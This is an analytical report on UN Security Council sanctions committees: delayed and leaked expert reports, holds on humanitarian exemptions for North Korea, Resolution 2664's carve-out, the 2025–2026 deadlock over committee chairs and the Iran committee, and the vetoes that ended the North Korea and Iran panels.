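The case involving the United States is less certain. In June 2012 the experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo submitted their report to the committee without its most awaited part, an annex on Rwanda's support for the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. The Congolese information minister suggested that Rwanda and its allies, including the United States, were trying to block the annex's publication (Congo Research Group). Human Rights Watch urged the United States and other Council members not to cover up violations.

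The delay also had a routine explanation, according to a blog post headed *DRC/RWANDA* (2012). The experts had finished the annex after the rest of the report because events in eastern Congo were moving fast, and the UN still had to edit and translate it. The American mission denied blocking anything and said it was studying new information. But a Reuters story carried by IOL quoted one diplomat as saying that the United States "would allow" publication in two weeks, which implies that it had not yet consented. Another diplomat defended the delay, saying Rwanda should have a chance to comment.

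On 26 June the Council decided to publish the annex, according to Agenzia Fides' *Controversy for the publication of a UN report*. The UN released all 48 pages on 2 July, a few days after part of the text leaked (Freedman, 2012, *U.N. Report Links Rwanda to Congolese Violence*). The State Department welcomed the release and said it was deeply concerned by the findings, in a statement that the advocacy group AFJN reproduced.

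The evidence supports the claim that the United States helped to delay the annex, but not that it tried to suppress the annex. This delay was easier to defend than the others because it lasted weeks, supporters gave a reason related to fairness, and the annex was eventually made public. Letting the accused reply before publication is good practice in most investigations. A committee could give every accused state a fixed period to reply, then publish the reply with the report, without letting any member decide whether the report is published.

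### What leaks do

Journalists obtained all or part of nearly every report described here before the UN released it, and the UN apparently never released the 2018 midterm report. Governments that block publication can therefore expect the press to report the findings anyway. Leaks also make it harder to edit a text in secret. Haley's accusation that the panel had changed its report was more believable because reporters had seen a summary of the August version.

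This impression makes leaks look a little more effective than they are, because outsiders mostly hear about blocked reports when somebody leaks them or complains. If members agreed to suppress a report and nobody talked, it would leave very little trace.

Leaks give the members a real grievance. Russia received the midterm report in confidence, found its contents in the press within days, and could then present its hold as a response to others' misconduct. Talmon argues that chairs and members who want transparency now prefer to leak reports and publicly expose the members that block them. He warns that these tactics may undermine trust and sharpen disagreements in the Council. This seems right, though he doesn't identify the source of any particular leak. A copy could come from any of the fifteen delegations, the Secretariat or the panel itself, so an accused government can suspect any of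 them.

Leaks may also make it harder for a panel to gather evidence. A government that expects its confidential letters to be leaked to a newspaper will probably answer the panel's next letter more carefully, or not at all. An intelligence service has even more reason to worry about leaks. It's hard to know how large this effect is, since governments have many other reasons not to cooperate with a panel.

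A leaked report is also much less useful than a published one. Most readers see only the parts that a journalist chose to quote, and they usually can't see the annexes, which contain the evidence. Even simple facts that the full text would quickly settle become uncertain. The Libya panel's confidential report of May 2020 contained an estimate of how many Wagner mercenaries had gone to Libya. The Associated Press gave it as between 800 and 1,200, while Security Council Report, summarising other press coverage, gave it as around 1,200.

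Accused governments benefit from the uncertainty. In September 2020 a reporter asked Anwar Gargash, the Emirati minister of state for foreign affairs, about the Libya findings. He said he wouldn't comment on a report he hadn't seen, and in the same briefing he "categorically" denied the "wild allegations" in the press. If the report had been published, he couldn't have given the first answer and would have had to dispute particular shipments and dates.

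In their 2026 report on Libya, the experts alleged that Arkenu, a private oil company founded in 2023, was used to divert more than $3 billion in less than two years. They also alleged that it was indirectly controlled by Saddam Haftar, the eastern commander's son, and Ibrahim Dabaiba, an adviser to the western government. In a letter to the Council, the rival government in eastern Libya rejected some of the findings. According to the Arabic edition of Asharq Al-Awsat, it argued that they lacked conclusive evidence, and asked for an independent review and for the replies of those accused to go on the official record.

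The eastern government's letter disputed a text that anyone could read. In August the chairman of Libya's Presidential Council, Mohamed al-Menfi, sent the panel's reports to the country's prosecutor general and asked for a judicial investigation of Arkenu, according to Xinhua's *Libya's Presidential Council refers UN reports on illegal oil exports to prosecutor* (2026). He wanted the prosecutor to establish how much oil had left the country, who had received the money, and whether any of it had reached the state.

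Published findings can still be useful many years later. Kapoor cites a 2017 Dutch appeal court judgment that referred to a panel report on Sierra Leone from December 2000, in which the experts had named the defendant. A court could hardly have given the same weight to a newspaper's account of a report the UN had never released. So a member that blocks publication still benefits even if the report leaks, because prosecutors and courts have no official text to use.

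## What did holds do to humanitarian exemptions, and what did Resolution 2664 change?

A hold on a humanitarian exemption keeps sanctions in force against people the Council says it doesn't want to harm, whereas a hold on a listing or a report spares the target. *Humanitarian Consequences* (Gordon, 2025) describes how members of the 661 Committee placed holds on Iraq's medical imports. Most accounts name the United States as the member that held up aid in the 1718 Committee, which oversees sanctions on North Korea. In December 2022, Resolution 2664 removed the need for aid groups to get permission under every UN asset freeze, but they still need it for much of the equipment they send to North Korea.

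### An application to the 1718 Committee

Food and medicine don't need an exemption, but Resolution 2397 banned machinery, vehicles and metals, which clinics and water projects can hardly do without. *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK* (Ryder, Ham and Park, 2025) counts 59 categories of blocked goods, including syringes, sterilisers, water pumps and greenhouses. The categories are so broad that most aid groups ask permission for everything they send, including goods that don't need it.

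Paragraph 25 of the same resolution lets the 1718 Committee exempt any activity, case by case, if aid work requires it. The committee explained how to apply in *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7*, which it issued on 6 August 2018 and updated in June 2023. Applicants describe the aid and the people who will receive it, and list every item with its quantity, value and, where possible, make and model. They also give the shipping dates, route, ports and payments, and name everyone involved, including the North Koreans. They explain how they will prevent diversion, the use of aid for a forbidden purpose.

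A government normally submits an exemption request on a charity's behalf. If it can't, the UN Resident Coordinator for North Korea can pass the request on. If that also fails, the charity can write to the committee's secretary. UN agencies, the Red Cross organisations and groups with two exemptions in the past 18 months can apply directly to the secretary. The North Korean government has no way to apply, according to Ryder, Ham and Park.

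Under the committee's no-objection procedure, a request that nobody questions can pass in about a week. A single hold stops the whole shipment, and the applicant's plans start to go out of date. Applicants have difficulty getting much of the information the committee wants without signing a supplier contract, which is risky before approval. If the supplier drops out or changes a model during the wait, the applicant must return to the committee. Ryder, Ham and Park also report that delays and rising costs have led some donors to withdraw.

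Once the committee approves a request, the group normally has nine months to deliver the goods, up from six before November 2020. The committee reportedly lengthened the period at the suggestion of the United States (Lee, *UN Extends Humanitarian North Korea Aid Sanctions Exemption Period to 9 Months*).

### How long approval took

The committee approved 15 requests in 2018, which took an average of 99 days. The slowest, from the Irish charity Concern Worldwide, took 165 days. In 2019 the average fell to 15 days, according to 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019), and the committee approved 38 requests. NK News noted that the low number of approvals in 2018 had come "amid complaints of U.S. obstruction".

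Members have five working days to object, so something else must account for most of the 99 days. Incomplete applications may explain some of the wait, since applicants had no official instructions until August. Holds probably explain much of the rest. An unsigned blog post, *Disabling humanitarian aid to North Korea* (2018), describes requests from an American charity, an Irish-based organisation and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. It says all three stalled because the United States asked for more time. The post is a poor source on its own, but it fits the complaints NK News mentioned and an Irish charity's long wait.

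The improvement in 2019 suggests that members could review an application in two weeks when they wanted to. The average slightly understates the wait, though, because it leaves out requests that were still pending. The French group Triangle Génération Humanitaire applied for exemptions for five projects in February, apparently in 2019. The committee soon approved items for two of them but didn't approve the other three until 1 August, NK News reported.

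By 1 April 2024 the committee had approved 101 requests, according to the 1718 Committee's *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*. It approved 53 of them in 2018 and 2019, and the other 48 in the following four years or so, about 11 a year. This drop isn't good evidence of more holds, because North Korea closed its borders in early 2020 and aid agencies withdrew their foreign staff. Several groups had approvals they couldn't use. Christian Friends of Korea, for example, got permission in August 2019 to send equipment for tuberculosis and hepatitis patients, and the committee had to keep extending it, eventually to December 2024.

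### An estimate of deaths from delay

38 North estimated that about 4,000 North Koreans died in 2018 because UN aid programmes reached fewer people than planned. It attributed at least 535 of these deaths to delays in the exemption process and the rest to a lack of money.

The method was to compare the number of people the UN agencies had planned to help with the number they reached, and estimate how many deaths the missing aid would have prevented. For instance, the UN reached only about 1% of the pregnant women for whom it had planned emergency birth kits. Earlier studies suggested that such kits reduce deaths among newborns by 35.5% and among mothers by 32.2%, so the missing kits might have saved 1,200 infants and 72 women. Similar calculations for malnutrition, vitamin A deficiency and unsafe water bring the total to 3,968 deaths. The Wilson Center's *Two years on, a sobering look at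 the human toll* gives more than 3,900 deaths, with the same numbers of children and pregnant women, so it appears to be the same estimate rather than independent support.

To isolate the effect of delay, 38 North assumed that each programme ran at half capacity while it waited an average of 99 days for approval. That equals about 50 lost days, or 13.6% of the year, and the estimated 535 deaths from delay are 13.5% of 3,968. The estimate therefore follows almost directly from the assumption of half capacity, which nobody measured. The same method would give about 270 deaths if the programmes had kept running at three quarters of capacity, and about 1,070 if they had stopped completely.

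A funding shortage also makes the estimate less certain. The UN asked for $111 million for North Korea in 2018 and received $27.2 million. An agency with a quarter of the money it requested might not have bought the equipment any sooner even with faster approval, so some of the 535 people would probably have died anyway. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out private charities and many UN programmes, and for malnutrition and water it counts only children under five. Delays probably caused deaths, but the figure of 535 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

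### Delays outside the committee

A hold is only one of several things that can keep a shipment out of North Korea. Aid groups have had great difficulty paying for anything there since their approved banking channel collapsed in 2017. Open Nuclear Network's *The impact of sanctions on humanitarian assistance to the DPRK* attributes banks' refusal to handle these payments to American sanctions, which threaten foreign banks with penalties, rather than to UN sanctions. It still considers the exemption process the main obstacle within the UN sanctions.

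American charities also need licences from their own government. Love North Korea Ministries had UN permission for a drinking-water project but missed the six-month delivery period, which it blamed on the US Treasury, according to NK News' *UN extends NGO’s North Korea sanctions exemption after slow U.S. approval*. Chinese customs officers have stopped goods that had a UN exemption.

Sanctions may discourage donors too. Ryder, Ham and Park found that UN aid appeals for North Korea fell short by an average of 57% in 2011–2014, when there were fewer than 20 new sanctions listings a year, and by 73% in 2016–2018, when there were more than 80. But North Korea's nuclear and missile tests could have caused both the listings and the donors' reluctance.

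The committee is responsible only for the time between application and decision. Outsiders can't tell how much of each wait came from holds, questions or missing paperwork, because the committee doesn't publish that breakdown.

### The American holds of 2025 and 2026

On 5 February 2026 the committee agreed to exempt 17 aid projects that had been pending since the first half of 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN Security Council to grant sanctions exemption for humanitarian aid* (2026) attributes the delay largely to American opposition, and an AFP story in the Dhaka Tribune, *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026), says Washington had blocked the approvals for months. Both relied on anonymous diplomatic sources, but in June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alimov, also welcomed the end of the American block in remarks carried by the Russian state news agency RIA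 Novosti (2026).

The projects were mostly for health care, clean water and nutrition. VOA's Korean service reported that eight of the approval letters, dated 6 February, covered X-ray and CT equipment for children, refrigeration for vaccines, and 1,000 jerrycans. The goods priced in the letters totaled at least $650,000.

The United States seems to have given way for diplomatic reasons. Two days before the decision, the South Korean foreign minister, Cho Hyun, met the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and a South Korean official described the coming step as a "good faith gesture" towards the North. *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (Kim, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper report that President Trump had approved the step himself. None of these accounts mentions any change to the projects or any new safeguard against diversion. Doubts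 about particular goods would be unlikely to disappear for all 17 projects on the same day.

The six-month limit on holds in the committee's 2018 rules doesn't appear to have helped, since all 17 requests would have reached it by early January 2026. The United States may have obtained extensions, or objected outright and later dropped the objection. The committee also may not have applied the limit.

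On 18 September 2026 the committee approved an application from IGNIS Community, an American charity, to send 125 items of rehabilitation equipment, worth about $106,751, for children with developmental disabilities in the north-eastern city of Rason. VOA's *UN approves US NGO's medical aid to North Korea* notes that the approval doesn't confirm that anything has arrived. *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the exemption was the first humanitarian one the committee had confirmed in four months, but the gap could reflect few applications as easily as holds.

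North Korea can also refuse aid that the committee has cleared. South Korea had an exemption for 1,431 pieces of medical equipment for a hospital near Pyongyang. In October Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, denounced the plan as an insult. She objected in particular to the application's mention of equipment shortages and worsening health conditions in the North, according to Ham Jiha of VOA's Korean service. The application process contributed to the offence, because it is hard to request a humanitarian exemption without describing a need.

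### What Resolution 2664 permits

The Council adopted Resolution 2664 on 9 December 2022, with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining. Ireland and the United States, which drafted it, wanted one standing rule for all UN sanctions regimes. Under the resolution, providing the payments, goods and services necessary for timely humanitarian aid or for other activities that support basic human needs no longer breaches a UN asset freeze, so nobody has to ask a committee first. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022), the rule also applies to future asset freezes unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise.

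An asset freeze locks the bank accounts of anyone on the sanctions list and forbids giving them money or goods. The list can include a company that an aid group can't avoid. One group in North Korea admitted to insuring its vehicles with a blacklisted company because the country had no other authorised insurer. Under Resolution 2664, a covered organisation could pay such a premium for its aid work without breaching the UN freeze.

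The carve-out covers UN bodies, international organisations, humanitarian organisations with observer status in the General Assembly, and charities that take part in UN appeals or UN-coordinated relief plans. It also covers their staff and the partners who carry out their work. When the Council voted, the United Arab Emirates warned that the carve-out might exclude some genuine charities. A committee can add them only if no member objects.

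### A shipment of medical equipment

Suppose a UN agency wants to send antibiotics, a steriliser, ten wheelchairs and a box of steel fittings to a North Korean hospital, and the only haulier available is on the UN sanctions list. Resolution 2664 exempts the whole operation from the asset freeze, including the haulier's fee. But Resolution 2397 separately bans goods by customs code. According to the UN Security Council, the banned codes are 72 to 83 for metals, 84 and 85 for machinery, and 86 to 89 for vehicles.

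| Part of the shipment | Asset freeze | Ban on metals, machinery and vehicles | Permission needed under these two measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier's fee | Carve-out applies | Doesn't apply | No |
| Antibiotics | Carve-out applies | Doesn't apply | No |
| Steriliser | Carve-out applies | Applies (code 84) | Yes |
| Wheelchairs | Carve-out applies | Applies (code 87) | Yes |
| Steel fittings | Carve-out applies | Applies (code 73) | Yes |

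The agency can pay the listed company without permission, but it needs the consent of all fifteen committee members to send a wheelchair. If a member places a hold, the agency can ship only the antibiotics.

Ryder, Ham and Park suggest that aid groups have kept applying to the committee because they find the new rules unclear. A simpler reason, according to the committee's notice, is that every other ban still requires an exemption. In October 2023, ten months after the Council adopted the carve-out, the International Committee of the Red Cross still needed an exemption to send spare vehicle parts.

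### Deciding once instead of every time

When exemptions are granted case by case, an aid group needs every committee member's consent each time it applies. Even if each of the fifteen members independently objected to only one request in a hundred, a group that made five requests a year would have a 53% chance of facing at least one objection that year.

In Resolution 2664, the Council consented to humanitarian payments once, in advance, so a member that objects to a particular payment to a listed company can no longer stop it with a hold. The member has to persuade the Council to change the rule, which takes nine votes and no veto. Any permanent member that supports the carve-out can therefore veto such a change.

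It also mattered that the Council voted on this decision itself, because India, as an elected member, could have blocked it in a committee but had no veto in the Council.

The carve-out still had to be acceptable to the permanent members, which is partly why it was at first temporary for the 1267 Committee's sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia had concerns about applying the carve-out to this regime, according to Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024). The general worry was that armed groups would take or tax the aid. Council members compromised on a two-year limit for this regime and no limit for the others.

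That limit left much of the old blocking power in place. The Council would have needed a new resolution to keep the carve-out after two years, and a single permanent member could have ended it by vetoing that resolution. The Council removed the limit by unanimously adopting Resolution 2761 on 6 December 2024. Russia appears to have been the only member to ask for another two-year term. A member that wants to end the carve-out from the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions now has to win a vote to repeal it.

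### Diversion and weaker scrutiny

India said it abstained because terrorist groups in its region had posed as charities to raise money and recruit fighters. It wanted stronger reporting and a more active role for the experts who monitor the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, and regretted that the final text didn't fully provide for these. A more general objection is that a committee may not notice that the same listed company keeps receiving aid money if nobody reviews transactions in advance.

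The Council responded by adding reporting duties. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, its most senior humanitarian official, has to brief each relevant committee every year, and aid groups have to supply information for the briefing within 60 days of a request. Aid groups must also make "reasonable efforts" to minimise any benefit to listed people, and the committees have to monitor the risk of diversion. In Resolution 2761, the Council asked aid groups to eliminate such benefits where they can, and added the effect on the people receiving aid to the topics of the yearly briefing.

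By December 2024, aid organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the carve-out had led to diversion, according to Global Observatory. This is reassuring, particularly from the experts, since aid organisations have an interest in keeping the carve-out. It is weaker evidence for places that few outsiders can observe.

The Council probably gave up less scrutiny than the objection implies. A committee reviews documents in New York, and it can't use a hold to find out who uses a wheelchair after delivery. That takes people on the ground or investigators, and North Korea has very few of either. The panel that was supposed to help monitor diversion there ended on 30 April 2024 (UN Security Council, *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, 2025). Aid groups say they can't gauge the need without access (NK News, *‘Impossible’ to gauge North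 Korean humanitarian need without access*), and tracing where the goods end up must be at least as hard.

This is a good reason to keep checking generators and drilling machines before they leave port, since a factory or an army could use them, but not to keep checking syringes. The panel recommended a "white list" of low-risk humanitarian goods that groups could send without asking. Paragraph 25 lets the committee grant exemptions only case by case, so a standing list would probably need a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

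## Can disagreement stop a committee from working at all?

Disagreement has almost completely stopped the Iran sanctions committee, and it slowed the others for much of 2025 and 2026. Members may fail to agree on who chairs the committees, or may reject the experts the Secretariat proposes for a panel, because chairs and experts need the consent of all fifteen members. The Council renews a panel's mandate by an ordinary vote, but a permanent member may veto the renewal.

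| Decision | Who can block it | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who chairs the committees | Any of the fifteen members | The Council's president does the urgent work |
| Who serves on a panel of experts | Any of the fifteen members | The posts stay empty |
| Whether a panel's mandate continues | Any permanent member, by veto | The panel ends on its expiry date |

### How members share out the chairs

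Five of the ten elected members leave the Council each year, and the posts they held become free. According to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026), the five incoming members first agree with each other and with the remaining elected members on who will take which post. The permanent members, who rarely chair committees themselves, must then approve the arrangement. The Council's working methods set a target of 1 October for provisional agreement, which members have never met.

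Members treat the list of chairs as a package, so no appointment is final until they have agreed on all of them. This makes bargaining easier, since a government that gives up one post can ask for another. But an objection to a single chair leaves every committee, and the Council's working groups on the same list, without a chair.

For years, disagreement over committee chairs caused only short delays. The talks of 2021 ran into early January, and those of 2023 into late January. But members did not agree on chairs for 2025 until 29 May of that year, shortly before the General Assembly elected the next five members. They still had not agreed on chairs for 2026 by mid-September, already the longest gap since the Council began recording the posts in a presidential note in 1979.

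### The dispute over the Iran committee

The elected members had presented their proposal for the 2026 list by October 2025, but the permanent members replied only in late December. The first objection apparently came from the United States, which didn't want Colombia to chair the Haiti committee at a time of tension between President Trump and the Colombian president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up the post that month, and several members expected a deal by January.

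Council members then could not agree on the 1737 Committee, which the Council created in 2006 to oversee its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The committee became inactive after the nuclear deal of 2015. In August 2025 the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal and triggered its "snapback" clause, which was meant to restore the earlier UN sanctions.

China and Russia argue that the three European governments had no legal right to use the clause and did not follow the proper procedure. In their view, all UN sanctions on Iran therefore ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire.

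Massoud, in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, describes a dispute over who should lead the Iran committee, but the more basic disagreement is over whether the committee exists. France, the United Kingdom and the United States believe it exists again, so they wanted the Iran post on the list of committee chairs. China and Russia refused any list that included the post because accepting a chair would have meant accepting the committee.

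From late March 2026, Colombia hosted informal meetings to resolve the deadlock. Under its plan, the members would first agree orally on a chair for the Iran committee, and representatives of the permanent and elected members would tell the Secretariat. The Iran committee would then meet and appoint its own chair, as a presidential note from 1998 allows. Finally, the Council's president would publish a list of all the other chairs, which would no longer need to mention Iran.

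Most members seem to have accepted this. It was a concession by the three Western permanent members, which had strongly opposed separating the Iran post from the rest. China and Russia were apparently uncomfortable with the third step, which required a meeting of the Iran committee. Although the plan kept the committee off the published list, they would still have had to go along with a meeting of a body they regard as abolished.

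Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions and had shown no interest in compromise. That account fits what happened to Colombia's plan, but it leaves out the Western members' part in the deadlock. For months they also refused to let the uncontested appointments go ahead without the Iran one, so committees such as those on Sudan and Haiti had no chair because of an unrelated dispute.

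### What committees could do without chairs

A 2023 presidential note provides that if members have not agreed on the chairs by 1 January, the Council's president takes over all the chairs' duties for that month. Members first used this arrangement in 2025. Since the note covers only January, they informally agreed to let the presidents in later months continue those duties.

The presidents kept the most urgent work going. They generally processed requests for listings and exemptions, and between March and June 2026 they chaired seven informal consultations on panel reports, including those on Libya, Haiti and Yemen. The 1718 Committee had no chair of its own when it approved humanitarian exemptions in February and September 2026, so a missing chair doesn't stop a decision that all fifteen members want.

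Most of the committees' optional work stopped. Committees could not receive briefings from UN agencies, or from their own experts between reports. Many didn't brief other UN members on the panels' findings. A president who serves for only a month also has little time to follow up on an unanswered letter or a stalled request, and cannot build the knowledge that a regular chair gains from working on one country and visiting it.

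The working groups did worse. The working group on children and armed conflict aims to adopt 14 sets of conclusions every two years on how warring parties treat children. In 2025, with only half a year to negotiate, it adopted one, on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Seven other reports from that year were still pending in mid-2026, including those on Syria, Myanmar and Somalia.

Some of this seems to have been deliberate. According to Security Council Report, certain members apparently think there would be less pressure to agree on chairs if the committees worked normally. That may be true, but it means members withheld work from a dozen committees to pressure governments that didn't appear to mind. Russia had little reason to hurry, since its ambassador was publicly complaining that several of these sanctions regimes had outlived their purpose.

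The arrangement also moved power to the permanent members, which held the presidency in four of the first nine months of 2026: the United Kingdom in February, the United States in March, China in May and France in September. China used its month to avoid circulating the Iran committee's report, because of its position on the committee. Members needed the report in late May so that they could review it before a briefing on the committee's work in early June, but it went out only when Colombia took over the presidency in June.

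The episode shows that the Iran committee was not completely inactive. It had a report, and Colombia had scheduled a briefing on it. The National nevertheless described the committee in September as without a head and unable to do any work, which is close to the truth for a sanctions committee's main functions. Russia and China opposed another push to reactivate it that month (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

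### The protest of August 2026

The elected members tried private pressure first. They called closed consultations on 21 May, where Denmark spoke for all ten, and on 30 July they wrote to the Council's president. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) quotes their "shared and deep concern".

On 19 August they issued a joint public statement with the five states due to join the Council in January 2027: Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe. The signatories called the delay the longest in the Council's history and appealed to "those who continue to withhold agreement", without naming them. The incoming members had their own reason to sign, because they couldn't negotiate their posts for 2027 without knowing which ones would be free.

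Forti saw the protest as one of the few sources of leverage the elected members had left. It doesn't seem to have worked quickly, since the chairs had still not been decided when Russia and China cast their vetoes on the Iran panel on 17 September.

It is unclear whether members have agreed since then. In early December the Council was in another deadlock, over the next Secretary-General, and ten rounds of secret straw polls had failed to produce a candidate, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. An agreement on chairs for 2026 reached at that point would have covered only the last few weeks of the year.

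### Proposed remedies

Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who heads Security Council Report, suggested several remedies to the Council in August, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026). The simplest is to appoint the uncontested chairs and keep negotiating about the rest. She also suggested letting a member keep its chair for its full two years on the Council, and having a continuing vice-chair fill in when a chair's post is vacant.

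Two-year terms for chairs would have helped some committees in 2026. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the Greek ambassador, Aglaia Balta, was chairing the North Korea committee. Greece was staying on the Council until the end of 2026, so she could have continued without any new agreement. The committees on Yemen and Sudan would still have lost their chair, because South Korea chaired both and was leaving the Council, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council’s Subsidiary Bodies* (2025). Those two would have needed a vice-chair, a role that has so far been largely symbolic.

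A more drastic idea is to assign the posts automatically, by alphabetical order, regional rotation or a draw, so that nobody could hold up the list. Some governments would get committees they have no interest in or no staff for, but that is probably a smaller problem than eight months without chairs.

None of these changes would have settled whether the Iran committee exists, but they would have stopped that dispute from spreading to the other committees. The main objection is that members would then have less incentive to resolve the contested post. After 2026 that objection looks weak, because leaving every committee without a chair for more than eight months did not produce a compromise on Iran.

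All of these ideas would presumably need another presidential note, which all fifteen members would have to agree on. The Council could try to vote instead. If appointing chairs is a procedural matter, nine votes are enough and no veto applies, so the ten elected members could win the vote on their own. Other members might well dispute that it is procedural. In any case, the elected members asked for better safeguards "while respecting the principle of consensus". They have reason to be careful about weakening that principle, because it lets each of them block committee decisions.

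### Panels without experts

One committee member's objection is enough to keep a candidate off a panel, so a panel can formally exist with nobody serving on it. In April 2026 the Secretariat proposed eight people for the Iran panel. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia rejected all of them.

The rejections probably had nothing to do with the candidates' qualifications, since the two governments recognise neither the committee nor the sanctions. Although they say the committee has ceased to exist, they had to object to block the experts, because silence counts as consent.

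The Iran panel is an extreme case. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of obstructing expert panels and described a wider pattern that included difficulties with the panels for the Central African Republic and Yemen. Her government had an interest in making the pattern look wide, but less partisan sources give her account some support. The United Nations' *Briefings by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council* (2025) records that ambassadors who were giving up their chairs in December 2025 also asked for quicker staffing. Slow staffing can have ordinary causes, though, such as a shortage of money or candidates.

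Blocking experts is the least visible of the three methods. The sanctions and the mandate stay in place, and the member never has to cast a public vote. A panel without its arms specialist, for example, will still produce a report, and readers may not notice which questions it had nobody to investigate.

### The vetoes on North Korea and Iran

A permanent member can close a panel by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, as Russia did to the North Korea panel in March 2024, after 14 years of UN monitoring.

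The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, recalled that veto in September 2026 and accused Russia of helping North Korea evade sanctions and of using North Korean ballistic missiles in Ukraine. If she is right, Russia closed a panel that would have had to investigate Russia's arms purchases. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, has presented the issue as one of policy. In August 2026 he called the sanctions on North Korea and several African countries a "favourite instrument of foreign policy pressure" and said the original reasons for them had become less relevant.

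A reasonable government could favor easing the sanctions for that reason, but it is a poor reason to end the monitoring while the sanctions remain. A panel could have helped Russia's case by documenting where the measures were pointless or harmful.

The Iran panel came next. Its mandate, which dates from a 2010 resolution, was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the American draft that would have extended it. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained. Russia had objected to holding the meeting, arguing that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and removed it from its list of business, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

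The panel still had no members when the veto ended it in September. The Secretariat had been unable to fill the posts after the rejections in April, so there was already no monitoring. After the veto, there can be none unless the Council adopts a new resolution.

The veto did force both sides to explain themselves. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of every veto to discuss it, and it discussed this one on 1 October. The Assembly holds no such meeting when a member rejects an expert or holds up a list of chairs.

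The Iranian news site Tabnak reported that China's deputy representative, Sun Lei, gave two reasons there. His legal reason was that the Europeans had not kept their own commitments under the 2015 deal or exhausted its procedures for settling disputes before triggering the snapback. The other was that reviving the sanctions would harm diplomacy. Sun blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal and on military action during negotiations. Nebenzia likewise said that only negotiations on an equal footing could resolve the crisis.

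The United States argued that the vetoes protected the guilty. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said his government had information that Russia transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, and gave this as an example of what the experts should have investigated (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The public cannot check the claim, partly because no experts are in place to investigate it.

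Russia's legal argument about Iran may be sincere, but it also serves Russia's interests, because sanctions that have lapsed can't forbid arms deals between Russia and Iran. The North Korea case makes self-interest harder to dismiss as a motive. Russia closed that panel even though nobody claimed that the sanctions had expired, so the legal argument can't explain both vetoes.

### What survives

The sanctions on North Korea still bind every UN member. They have no end date, so Russia would need a new resolution to lift them, and the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto it. The panel that monitored the sanctions, however, had a mandate that needed regular renewal, so Russia could end it with a veto that the Western members had no way to override.

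The Iran sanctions are in the same position if the snapback was valid. The British government says they "remain fully in force" and bind every state (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). Waltz said the UN website lists them as active (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). The listing reflects the Secretariat's view, but it can't settle a legal dispute between permanent members. In practice, a bank in Paris will treat the sanctions as law but a Russian arms exporter won't.

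No investigators appointed by the Council now report on compliance with either regime. A diplomat still briefs the Council on the North Korea committee's work every 90 days, and China's diplomat did so in May 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency still reports on Iran's nuclear programme, and its board referred Iran to the Council in September, but its remit does not cover arms shipments or frozen bank accounts.

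Governments have started to build substitutes outside the Council. Eleven states set up their own monitoring team for North Korea, and Waltz announced that the United States would form a multilateral panel for Iran and invite others to join, without saying how it would work. Russia and China can't veto such a body or reject its experts, but they can ignore its letters and describe its findings as the opinion of their rivals.

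## Which voting rules keep one member from blocking a decision?

A voting rule sets how many members must agree and what happens if they don't. That default determines who gains from a deadlock. In a sanctions committee, one objection keeps a name off the list. Under reverse consensus, a proposal takes effect unless all the members agree to stop it, so a member that wants to block it has to persuade everyone else, including the proposal's supporters.

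Governments have accepted a reversed default for removing names from the Al-Qaida list, for trade disputes, for chemical weapons inspections and in the nuclear deal with Iran. These rules differ in how many members it takes to stop an action, and each has run into trouble at a step it didn't cover.

### Getting off the Al-Qaida list

The 1267 Committee makes an exception to the consensus rule for some removals from its sanctions list. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews petitions from people and groups on the list. In 2011, Resolution 1989 gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations the force they have today.

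Lionel Dumont's removal from the list in 2025 illustrates the procedure. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, gives the dates in *Letter dated 28 March 2025 from the Ombudsperson* (2025). He sent the petition to the committee on 28 December 2023. He spent six months gathering information from governments and another four in dialogue with the petitioner, then submitted a report on 28 October 2024. He presented it to the members in person on 23 December.

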